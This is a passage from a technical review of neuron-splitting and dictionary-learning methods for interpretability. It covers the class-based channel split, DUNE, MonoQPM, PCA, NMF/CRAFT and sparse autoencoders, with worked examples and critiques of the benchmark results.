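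The difference is much larger if the channel also responds to a third thing. Suppose another upstream channel, with a weight of 2, responds to orcas but never to clocks or cauliflowers. Its average contribution is 0 for both classes, so its connection belongs to neither concept and all three new channels keep it. An orca photo that activates the upstream channel at 1 then gives each of them a value of 2. The total is still correct (2 + 2 − 2 = 2), but the clock and cauliflower channels both remain polysemantic. Setting the cauliflower channel to 0 would also remove the response to orcas.

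Hesse and colleagues split channels into only two concepts at a time. They say one can break a larger mixture into pairs and expect applying the method repeatedly to work, but they did not test this. In the example, a second round could divide the clock channel into clocks and orcas, and the cauliflower channel into cauliflowers and orcas. That would produce two orca channels, and the residual would still contain a third copy with a negative sign.

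### Results on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues tested the method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the training images to split the channels and the validation images to evaluate them. They chose this layer for simplicity and because they expected class labels to suit later layers better.

The main example is channel 1660, which is relevant to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The average relevance vectors of the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold. On validation photos of digital clocks, the first new channel had almost the same distribution of values as the original channel, while the second was mostly inactive. Photos of cauliflowers produced the opposite pattern.

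The explicit split also made feature visualisation clearer, although this was demonstrated for only one channel. Hesse and colleagues visualised each channel with the MACO technique. The image for the original channel mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of digital clocks, whereas the images for the new channels mostly showed one or the other. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image, perhaps because the two channels still share many connections.

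The photos shown beside these images are weaker evidence because they don't show how often each class occurs among the original channel's top images. Hesse and colleagues took patches from the 16 images that activated each channel most strongly and displayed six of them, with equal numbers from the two classes if both were present.

Hesse and colleagues then averaged the results over every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemanticity, but they do not report how many did. The percentages below give each new channel's value relative to the original channel's.

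| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

On average, each new channel responds strongly to its own class and slightly negatively to the other. Negative weights can explain why some values are above 100% and others below zero. Suppose an upstream channel contributes −0.3 for clocks and 0 for cauliflowers. Since 0 is greater than −0.3, the connection goes to the cauliflower channel and not the clock channel. The original channel's value for a clock photo is now 1.9. The clock channel's value is 2.2, or 116% of that, and the cauliflower channel's is −0.1, or −5%. Assigning the cauliflower channel an input that weakens the response to clocks makes both channels look more selective than dividing only the positive inputs would.

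The published averages do not quite fit the proof. The first two percentages minus the third should equal 100%, but the rows give 105% and 104%, differences too large to come from rounding. The totals would exceed 100% if the rule deleted some connections with negative contributions from all three channels, but the averages alone are not enough to tell whether it did. The paper's text also swaps the −9% and −21% shown in the table. The table's order is more plausible, because swapping the values would make the totals 93% and 116%.

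The averages come without any measure of spread. An average of −9% could mean that the second channel is nearly silent for every split, or that it is at 40% for one split and −58% for another. The plots for channel 1660 support the first interpretation, but only for that channel.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the residual carries very little information and may not need an explanation, because it is low. However, they measured it only on images from the two classes that defined each split. The orca concept in the example would add nothing to the residual on photos of clocks or cauliflowers, but would fully activate it on photos of orcas. Measuring the residual on all the ImageNet classes would show whether the channel still has other concepts to separate.

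### Scoring with the labels that defined the concepts

Class labels define the two concepts in each split, and Hesse and colleagues choose *ρ* to make the new channels respond as differently as possible to the two classes. The final score measures the same difference. Using validation images prevents the method from succeeding by fitting peculiarities of the training photos, but the score still measures what the split was designed to maximize.

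Some of the success follows from how the method chooses connections. Before the nonlinearity, the clock channel's average value on clock photos is the constant plus the average contributions of the connections it keeps. The method used these same averages to choose which connections to keep, so one can predict from the average relevance vectors that the clock channel will respond more to clocks than to cauliflowers. The validation images mainly test whether new photos of a class drive the channel the same way the training photos did.

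The score can still distinguish a good split from a bad one. Suppose a channel detects fur through two upstream channels, each with a weight of 1, and spaniels activate them at (1, 0.8) while terriers activate them at (0.8, 1). With *ρ* = 0.9, the method would give one connection to each breed. On photos of spaniels, the spaniel channel would have 56% of the original value and the terrier channel 44%. Assigning connections at random would also give each new channel about half of the value on average. The published results are far from an even division, which is good evidence that the two classes drive these channels through largely separate connections.

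Giving two classes separate connections does not guarantee that each new channel detects only one concept. Suppose the original channel responds to glowing digits and black plastic in photos of clocks, and to a bumpy white texture in photos of cauliflowers. The method could put the digits and the plastic in the clock channel and the texture in the cauliflower channel. Both new channels would get a perfect score, because the score treats everything the channel detects in photos of clocks as a single concept.

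A measure that doesn't use the labels, such as CLIP distances or human judgments, could show this. Hesse and colleagues used neither, so their main evidence of coherence, apart from class-based scores, is the visualisations of channel 1660. Such a comparison should also include a random split, to check that any gain does not come just from having more channels. Bağcı and colleagues used a random split, but their main experimental comparison does not include the class-based split.

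The method also treats each channel separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that networks encode some concepts in combinations of channels, but argue that each channel still carries information that could count as a concept. If many channels respond to both clocks and cauliflowers, splitting each one would produce many partial clock detectors, and a researcher would still have to work out how they combine.

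### Later use and criticism

Later papers mostly cite the method without testing it further. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that a channel need not represent a single interpretable concept. The paper also criticises other methods that give each class its own set of concepts, because this limits what researchers can learn about how a network shares concepts between classes. In the FaCT model, for example, several classes use the same wheel concept.

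That criticism applies only partly to the class-based split. The method starts with channels that several classes use, and it leaves a channel whole if the classes drive it in similar ways. A channel that detects wheels through the same upstream channels in buses and in bicycles would therefore stay whole. But when the method does split a channel, it can only do so by class.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) cites the method only in passing. Its approach builds on clustered compositional explanations, the logical formulas for a neuron's activation ranges. Users can type in any concepts they want to test, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears. This vocabulary is finer than class names, but the approach describes the neuron without splitting it.

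*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the new channels' parameters as tuned during training, in a network that performs comparably to the original. This is inaccurate. Hesse and colleagues calculate the new weights from an already trained network, and they designed their construction to reproduce the original output exactly, not just to reach similar accuracy.

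The most direct criticism comes from Bağcı and colleagues, who include three of the method's four developers. They classify the method as explicit and lossless, but object that it requires labels and adds a residual channel with no clear interpretation. They also note that it has been demonstrated only on convolutional networks.

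## Splitting neurons without labels or approximation error

DUNE replaces a neuron with several real units, as the class-based method does, but it needs no labels and adds no residual channel. It clusters contribution vectors to find the neuron's concepts, then divides the neuron's incoming weights among new units whose values add up to the neuron's original value. *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) first presented the method as ELUDe, short for "explicit, lossless, unsupervised disentanglement".

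### From clusters to weights

DUNE works on one neuron at a time, in four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the examples on which the neuron's value is highest. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a separate activation vector, or token, for each one. DUNE counts each token as a separate example.
2. Compute the contribution vector for each example and scale it to length one, so that only the pattern of contributions matters and not their total size.
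3. Cluster these vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. Average the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to it, and scale the average to length one.
4. Create one new unit, or subunit, per cluster and divide the neuron's incoming weights among them. Adding up the subunits' values gives the neuron's value.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and can leave out points that fit none of them, such as the fur coat that PURE would assign to the boar cluster. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE does not split the neuron.

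The user still has to choose the minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues set it at 1,000 examples for most tests on DINOv2-B/14, the base-size version of an image network trained without labels. They took two random tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million tokens, and kept the 400,000 that activated a neuron most. A behaviour 50 times rarer than the neuron's main one could therefore supply about 8,000 examples, enough for its own cluster. Dreyer and colleagues used only 100 images.

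The method divides the weights with a margin rule. For the connection from upstream unit *j*, let *r*ⱼ be that unit's entry in a cluster's average vector. A set of clusters wins the connection if

*ρ* × (smallest |*r*ⱼ| inside the set) > (largest |*r*ⱼ| outside the set),

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. The winners' subunits share the weight equally. If no set wins, all the neuron's subunits share it equally.

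The neuron that responds to clocks and cauliflowers has weights (2, 1.5, 0.5) and contribution vectors (2, 0, 0.2) for clocks and (0, 1.8, 0.2) for cauliflowers. Scaled to length one, these vectors are about (0.995, 0, 0.100) and (0, 0.994, 0.110). With *ρ* = 0.5, the first connection goes to the clock subunit and the second to the cauliflower subunit. The two subunits split the third connection's weight equally because half of 0.110 is less than 0.100.

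| Unit | Weights | Clock photo | Cauliflower photo | Photo of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Clock subunit | (2, 0, 0.25) | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Cauliflower subunit | (0, 1.5, 0.25) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

DUNE divides the third weight instead of copying it, so it needs no residual.

The rule can behave oddly with three or more clusters. Suppose a connection's entries are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and *ρ* is 0.5. The first cluster wins on its own because 0.4 is greater than 0.3, but the first two also win as a pair because 0.15 is greater than 0.1. Bağcı and colleagues' original statement of the rule requires exactly one set to win. Taken literally, it would divide this connection's weight equally among all three subunits because two sets win, although the connection matters eight times as much to the first cluster as to the third.

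### Why the sum is exact

Let *s*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ be the share of weight *w*ⱼ that goes to subunit *c*. Whichever way the margin rule decides, the shares of each weight add up to 1. DUNE also divides the neuron's constant *b*, giving each subunit a part *b*⁽ᶜ⁾ in proportion to its average share of the weights, so these parts add up to *b*. A subunit's value is

*z*⁽ᶜ⁾ = *b*⁽ᶜ⁾ + Σⱼ *s*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾*w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

and the sum over all subunits is

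Σ_c *z*⁽ᶜ⁾ = Σ_c *b*⁽ᶜ⁾ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ Σ_c *s*ⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ = *z*.

As with the class-based split, any nonlinearity has to come after the sum. But DUNE can handle negative contributions because it compares absolute values. If a connection lowers the neuron's value equally for both concepts, DUNE divides it, whereas the class-based rule would delete it.

The proof makes no use of the clusters, so exactness is no evidence that the subunits are interpretable.

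Without a residual, anything the clusters don't explain ends up in the subunits. Suppose the neuron has a fourth connection, with a weight of 2, from a unit that detects orcas, and orcas are too rare to form a cluster. Neither cluster accounts for that connection, so its weight is split evenly and each subunit gets a weight of 1. An orca photo then activates the clock and cauliflower subunits equally.

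### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with seven types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and several other methods on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14. The layer has 768 neurons, and both DUNE and the SAEs expanded it to about eight times as many units. The table includes four of the seven SAE types. The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a method's units won with the vision-language models.

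| Units | C-Score | Win rate | Accuracy | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 42.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 27.3% | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 55.8% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 49.2% | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 57.0% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE raises coherence from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.85 without losing accuracy, while the best competing method reaches 56.92. DUNE's lead is smaller when similarity is measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2 itself, with an average clarity of 0.68 against 0.66 for Matching Pursuit. On SIM@1, which tests whether one named concept predicts a unit's activations, DUNE scored 34.09, the best competing method 33.01 and the original neurons 10.49. DUNE's score varied by about 0.85 between datasets, so DUNE and the best competing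 method are close to tied on this measure.

Semi-NMF, which rebuilds each activation vector by adding non-negative amounts of learned directions, scored higher than DUNE with the model judges, winning 78.1% of its comparisons. However, its inexact reconstruction reduced accuracy to 78.3%, and its units had lower CLIP clarity (0.56) than the original neurons (0.60). The judges were given fewer images per unit than CLIP clarity uses, so Semi-NMF's units may be coherent only for their strongest activations. In the ELUDe version of the paper, which didn't include Semi-NMF, the paper's own method ranked first with the judges.

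DUNE's results were less consistent on other networks and with other numbers of units. In every row except the first, the judges ranked DUNE against four SAEs and the original neurons.

| Network | DUNE's rank with judges | C-Score, DUNE / best SAE | SIM@1, DUNE / best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 1 of 12 | 71.1 / 59.2 | 42.9 / 45.1 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 3 of 6 | 65.9 / 61.4 | 30.2 / 37.2 |
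| ConvNeXtV2-B | 4 of 6 | 32.7 / 30.4 | 18.5 / 33.0 |
| DINOv2-B/14, about 4 times as many units | 4 of 6 | 62.7 / 62.0 | 28.6 / 40.4 |
| DINOv2-B/14, SAEs 16 times as many units | 1 of 6 | 66.8 / 55.4 | 36.2 / 30.2 |

The ViT-B/16 result on SIM@1 is uncertain because the leading Archetypal SAE's score varied by about 8 points between datasets. The result for ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, is clearer. Its original neurons scored 18.2 on SIM@1, so splitting them barely raised the score, while the best SAE reached 33.0. The last row slightly disadvantages DUNE, which produced only about 11 times as many units as there were neurons.

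How the researchers chose each method's settings may also have affected the results. They chose the SAE settings for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. DUNE's default clustering settings had the highest C-Score of the nine combinations reported for the fourfold split, but also the lowest SIM@1 (28.6, compared with up to 39.2 for the others). Different defaults could therefore have lowered DUNE's C-Score and raised its SIM@1.

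### The trade-off between coherence and faithfulness

Bağcı and colleagues argue that earlier methods gain coherence by giving up faithfulness. The DINOv2 comparison only weakly supports this. Matching Pursuit's units were more coherent than those of the other SAEs, and it also reconstructed the layer better than all of them except JumpReLU. JumpReLU's reconstruction was nearly perfect, but its units were less coherent than the original neurons.

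The trade-off is clearer within a single design. Google DeepMind has published SAEs for its small language model Gemma 3 270M at three levels of sparsity. As *R*² rises from 78.1% to 83.4% to 87.7%, the score for how well a written description predicts a unit's activity falls from 77.3 to 74.4 to 71.7.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation, gives a similar result. When PCA kept a quarter of the directions in DINOv2-B/14, SIM@1 was 14.5 and *R*² was 84%. Keeping all of them made reconstruction exact but lowered SIM@1 to 9.1, below the original neurons' score. PCA is only one possible rotation, so a better one may exist.

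How much exactness matters in practice depends on the network. In DINOv2-B/14, replacing the layer's output with the Matching Pursuit reconstruction lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. In the ViT-B/16 trained with labels, no SAE lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, so a user who cares only about accuracy on that task would gain little from an exact method. The case for exactness is stronger when studying rare behaviour, which an average over ordinary test images can easily miss.

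### What the gain comes from

Splitting each neuron's weights at random into eight times as many units left the C-Score almost unchanged and raised SIM@1 only to 13.4. DUNE's gain therefore comes from how it divides the weights, not from the number of units.

Using k-means instead of HDBSCAN, with the other steps unchanged, lowered the C-Score from 64.9 to 52.7 but slightly raised SIM@1, from 34.1 to 35.6. So HDBSCAN's advantage also depends on the measure. None of the experiments clusters activation vectors and then divides the weights according to DUNE's rule, so they don't isolate how much the contribution vectors add.

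The margin *ρ* matters much less. By default, DUNE tries 20 values for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own cluster relative to the others. Bağcı and colleagues compared this with a single fixed value for every neuron in the fourfold split. The C-Score stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for every value from 0.05 to 0.95, and dropped to 50.1 at 1. At 0.05, DUNE assigns a connection to a set of clusters only if the connection's contribution is more than 20 times as large there as in the other clusters. Since coherence was just as high at that setting, a few very specific connections probably account for most of it.

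DUNE also produced similar subunits when Bağcı and colleagues repeated it on the same data. The average cosine similarity between matched units was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the most stable SAE and 0.78 for Matching Pursuit. But the comparison favours DUNE because the SAEs started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no random starting point and its runs differed only through small numerical variations in the clustering software. Because every run used the same tokens, the test also doesn't show whether a different sample of images would produce the same concepts.

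### Removing an object from a caption

To test whether switching off subunits is useful, Bağcı and colleagues split a layer in the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. They used 2,955 pairs, each with a photo and an object in it, covering 37 kinds of object.

For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was in the photo and estimated how much each unit pushed the answer towards "yes". They then changed the units responsible for a chosen share of that push and had the model write a new caption. Another language model checked whether the object was still mentioned.

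| Intervention | Target object gone | Other objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons, 100% of the push, set to zero | 18.9% | 77.7% |
| DUNE, 80% of the push, set to zero | 54.1% | 67.0% |
| DUNE, 100% of the push, set to zero | 69.1% | 56.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE, best setting | 52.9% | 60.4% |

The SAE did best with a different intervention, which set the units responsible for 20% of the push to minus half their maximum. DUNE removed the target about as often and kept somewhat more of the other objects, but removing the target in 69% of captions still meant losing 44% of the other objects. In one example, suppressing the subunits that supported "car" also removed the windshield and the intersection from the caption. In another, the caption changed from a train to a tractor on a gravel path.

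These results also show that approximation alone can remove objects from a caption, before any intervention. Passing the activations through the Archetypal SAE without changing any units left only 79.8% of the other objects in the caption. The figure was 95.1% for Matching Pursuit and 97.1% for DUNE, about the same as for the unaltered network.

DUNE's advantage over the original neurons may come partly from having smaller pieces. Suppose a neuron pushes the answer towards "yes" by 1, the sum of 3 from one subunit and −2 from another. Switching off the whole neuron removes a push of 1, while switching off only the positive subunit removes a push of 3. A random split would also produce positive and negative parts, but Bağcı and colleagues did not include one in this test.

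The researchers also chose different units for each photo, so the test doesn't show that DUNE had found a "dog subunit" that works everywhere. The ELUDe version of the paper came closer to showing this by automatically labelling the subunits in advance. The original caption for one photo described a dog in a bandana and sunglasses on a motorcycle. With the "dog" subunits suppressed, the model described a man wearing the bandana and sunglasses.

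### Language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, producing more than 25 times as many subunits as neurons. The table shows results for one layer of each model. "Rival" means the best SAE or transcoder on that test. A transcoder is like an SAE but learns to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its output. The first two rows test a written description of each unit, and the last tests whether a separate text-embedding network can distinguish passages that activate the unit from passages that don't.

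| Test | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: DUNE | Gemma: rival | Qwen: neurons | Qwen: DUNE | Qwen: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages activate the unit | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| How strongly | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Finding the intruder | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Telling passages apart by embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 60.1 |

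DUNE's subunits were easier to describe than the original neurons, but they scored barely above the 20% chance level on the intruder test. DUNE led only in predicting activation strength in Gemma, where every method scored poorly. Its reconstruction was exact in both models, while the transcoder with the best intruder score in Gemma had an *R*² of just 54%.

DUNE's results improve when the evaluation counts only stronger activations. Raising the threshold from 1% to 25% of a unit's maximum activation increased DUNE's description score in Gemma from 75.9 to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. Its intruder score reached 38.3 at a threshold of 75%, but the BatchTopK SAE still scored higher, at 42.6.

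A 1% threshold may be too strict, but a high threshold favors DUNE by excluding the subunits' weak values. Those values also need explaining, because the subunits reproduce the neuron exactly only when the sum includes them.

Individual cases look more encouraging than the averages. One Gemma neuron responded to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, including a passage about chicken and waffles. DUNE split it into 24 subunits, and the six sampled for testing responded to wailing sounds, sports statistics, measurements, class definitions in program code, copyright notices and mathematical notation. However, the description test can miss that a neuron responds to unrelated things. An automatic description of the unsplit neuron as "mathematical limits and infinity" scored 0.93, although it doesn't fit the passage about chicken and waffles.

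### Cost and limits

DUNE is slow to set up but adds little processing time afterwards. Bağcı and colleagues used unoptimised code that handled neurons one at a time, and splitting the last layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Each layer needs to be split only once. The split network then processed a batch of 256 images in 436 milliseconds, compared with 374 for the unaltered network and 408 to 418 for most of the SAEs.

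DUNE applies to linear layers and to convolutions that act on one image position at a time. Bağcı and colleagues leave attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, for future work. Attention multiplies activations by other activations instead of by fixed weights, so DUNE has no weights to divide.

Like the class-based method, DUNE treats each neuron separately, so several neurons can produce subunits for the same concept. This is likely in the transformers tested here, which add the outputs of these neurons to a running total without first applying a function like ReLU. Elhage and colleagues argue that features have little reason to align with such neurons, so one concept may be spread over many. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits whose values are highly correlated, but deleting a duplicate would change the sum. To keep the output exact, a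 researcher would have to merge the duplicates or keep them in the calculation and ignore them only during interpretation.

Subunits are also dense, meaning that most are nonzero on most inputs, and their values can be negative. Most of the SAEs in the comparison aimed for about 20 active units per token, whereas all of DUNE's roughly 6,000 subunits in DINOv2-B/14 contribute to the output, and large positive and negative values can cancel. This makes it harder to explain what the layer did on a particular image with a short list of concepts.

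### A split that changes the output on purpose

An exact split also preserves mistakes that polysemanticity causes. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) splits features to remove such mistakes. It starts with QPM, an image classifier in which each class's score is the sum of at most five features. Suppose a gull class and a car class share a feature, and a photo of a car raises that feature to 5. The gull score also rises by 5. MonoQPM splits the feature into a gull concept and a car concept and connects each class only to its own, so the car no longer adds to the gull score. DUNE's subunits would still sum to 5 and preserve the mistake, which is right for explaining a network but not for improving it.

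MonoQPM clusters inputs by which ReLUs in the network are on or off. It compresses each input's on/off pattern to a single number, partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels to find the direction that best separates known groups. It then fits different numbers of bell curves to these values and chooses how many to use by balancing fit against complexity.

To check the splits, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of bird and car photos, where a feature shared between a bird and a car is very unlikely to represent one concept. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every such feature, across several network designs. They also measured how many classes the model has to list to include the correct one with a chosen probability. For a probability of 88% on ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists averaged 66% of the length of the unsplit QPM's.

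## Replacing neurons with a learned set of directions

Splitting neurons one at a time is awkward when many neurons share a concept, because each one yields only a fragment of it. A researcher can instead decompose the whole layer at once. This means choosing a set of directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, known as a dictionary, and writing each activation vector as a weighted sum of them:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

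The coefficients *z*₁ to *z*ₘ then replace the neurons' values. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activation vectors, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them, and that rule determines what the method treats as a concept.

### Directions of greatest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation vector and finds the direction of greatest variation. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does much the same without subtracting the average. Neither can produce more directions than the layer has neurons.

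Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a researcher crops photos of people using chain saws. The table lists each crop's activation vector, its dot products with the two singular directions, and its coefficients for two "parts" found by another method.

| Crop | Activation vector | Singular direction 1 | Singular direction 2 | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw blade | (2, 1, 0) | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
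| Head | (0, 1, 2) | 1.73 | −1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Blade and head | (2, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle neuron responds equally to blades and heads, and so does the first singular direction, (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The second, (0.71, 0, −0.71), is positive for blades and negative for heads. Together, the two directions reconstruct the activations for every crop exactly, but neither corresponds to a single object. PCA finds the same two directions in the opposite order.

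In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) start with the singular directions found by applying SVD to a layer of Inception V3, then rank them for each class. They score an image on a direction by multiplying its activation along that direction by the rate at which the class score rises along it. A direction ranks highly for a class if its average score on images of that class is many standard deviations above its average on other images. This ranking requires labels, although SVD itself does not.

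The top direction for police vans responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs' chests. Graziani and colleagues applied O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering procedure to the images that scored highest along this direction, and obtained one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur. In the layer they examined, most singular directions did not need splitting, whereas many neurons had two or more clusters. A rotation therefore seems to remove some polysemanticity, although these counts depend on the clustering threshold.

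Thirty people picked the odd one out of five highlighted image regions with 88% accuracy, so the directions were fairly coherent. Graziani and colleagues also zeroed the weights most involved in each class's top five directions. The network's accuracy on held-out images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%, and to 73.4% when they zeroed random weights instead. The zeroed weights clearly matter, but this is weaker evidence about the directions themselves, because zeroing a weight also removes its effect on every other direction.

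### Parts that can only add up

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) produced the two parts in the table. It allows no negative numbers in the directions or the coefficients, so one part cannot cancel another. With two directions, it finds (2, 1, 0) for blades and (0, 1, 2) for heads, and the activation vector for the crop with both is their sum. The polysemantic middle neuron has a nonzero entry in both directions.

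Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use NMF to explain an image classifier one class at a time. They collect the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and record the activation vectors of crops from those images. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix *A*, they find non-negative matrices *U* and *W* that minimise

½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖²,

which is half the total squared error. The columns of *W* are the directions, and each row of *U* holds one crop's coefficients. For a new image, they keep *W* fixed and find the non-negative coefficients with the smallest error.

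For chain saws, the directions seemed to represent the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. CRAFT measures each direction's importance by varying the coefficients and calculating how much of the resulting variation in the class score comes from that direction. This helped explain why a ResNet50 had classified a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

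CRAFT uses far fewer directions than the layer has neurons, which works because the images of one class contain relatively few concepts. Like other methods that learn separate concepts for each class, it cannot show which concepts the classes share. If a direction is hard to interpret, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concepts.

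NMF requires non-negative activations, like those after a ReLU. Semi-NMF drops this requirement by allowing negative numbers in the directions. In Bağcı and colleagues' test, which used models as judges, semi-NMF's units won the most comparisons on DINOv2-B/14, but on the ViT-B/16 trained with labels they won 47%, compared with 63% for the best sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can separate more features than a layer has neurons because they use a much larger dictionary of directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses SAEs with 73,728 directions on a layer of 2,304 neurons. This many directions can be combined in countless ways to rebuild each activation vector, and an SAE learns to use only a few at a time.

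An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a coefficient for each direction, and the decoder adds up the directions:

*z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*),

*â* = *Dz* + *c*.

The columns of *D* are the directions, the rows of *E* are the weights that detect them, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. In the original design, training minimises the average of

|*a* − *â*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most coefficients at zero, and *λ* sets its strength. The directions all have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient, which would not make the coefficients any sparser.

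In the earlier triangle of three features on two neurons, suppose the SAE has already learned the directions of A, B and C and uses them as the rows of *E*. Let *λ* be 0.2, *c* be zero and *b* be −0.1 for every unit. An input that contains only A, at strength 2, has the activation vector (1.73, 1).

1. The dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1.
2. Adding *b* gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and the ReLU turns these into (1.9, 0, 0).
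3. The decoder computes 1.9 × (0.87, 0.5) = (1.65, 0.95).
4. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

If the directions were the two neurons' axes, rebuilding this vector would take two active units, and the lowest possible loss would be 0.53. Training therefore favours A's direction over those axes, even though the loss contains no information about what A is.

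The example also shows a flaw in the penalty. The true strength of A is 2, but reducing the coefficient to 1.9 lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.39. Newer designs try to avoid this shrinkage by changing how the encoder sets coefficients to zero. Suppose an encoder with four units processes two inputs:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the rule | 2.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.3 |
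| ReLU, shrunk by 0.2 | 1.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0 |

TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each input and needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across the whole batch, averaging *k* per input, so a complicated input can use more units than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and leaves values above it unchanged. Units that these rules never select receive no training signal from the reconstruction, so TopK SAEs usually have an extra loss that trains inactive units to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

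Matching pursuit replaces the encoder's single pass with a series of steps. It finds the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction's contribution from the activation vector, and repeats this on what remains. Suppose an input contains A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, so its activation vector is (0.87, 1.5). The vector's dot product with A is 1.5 and with B is 0, so the simple encoder above would miss B. Matching pursuit first subtracts 1.5 times A. The remainder has a dot product of 0.75 with B, so the second step finds it. The steps make the method slow. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests, it took 1,083 milliseconds per batch, more than twice as long as the other SAEs.

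A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, which makes it useful for tracing circuits. In DINOv2-B/14, the transcoder's units had a C-Score of 35.8, no better than the original neurons.

### How sparsity splits and absorbs concepts

An SAE's training objective favors directions that help reconstruct the activation vectors with few active units. These directions often correspond to natural properties of the input, but the same objective can also split a concept into pieces or leave out some of its examples.

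Suppose each dog photo's activation vector has length one, and the vectors for spaniels and terriers point 40 degrees apart. A single "dog" direction halfway between them leaves a squared error of 0.12 on each photo. Giving each breed its own direction removes this error while still activating only one unit per photo. If dogs appear in 10% of inputs, the extra unit reduces the average error by 0.012. Using that unit for a missing concept that appears in 0.5% of inputs would reduce it by at most 0.005, so training would split the dog direction by breed before it learned the rare concept.

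Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting in 2023, when they applied SAEs of different sizes to a small language model. A small dictionary had one unit for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had separate units for the letters, the digits, and strings that encoded ordinary text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues found more generally that features vary with dictionary size, and concluded that an SAE's units are not a canonical set.

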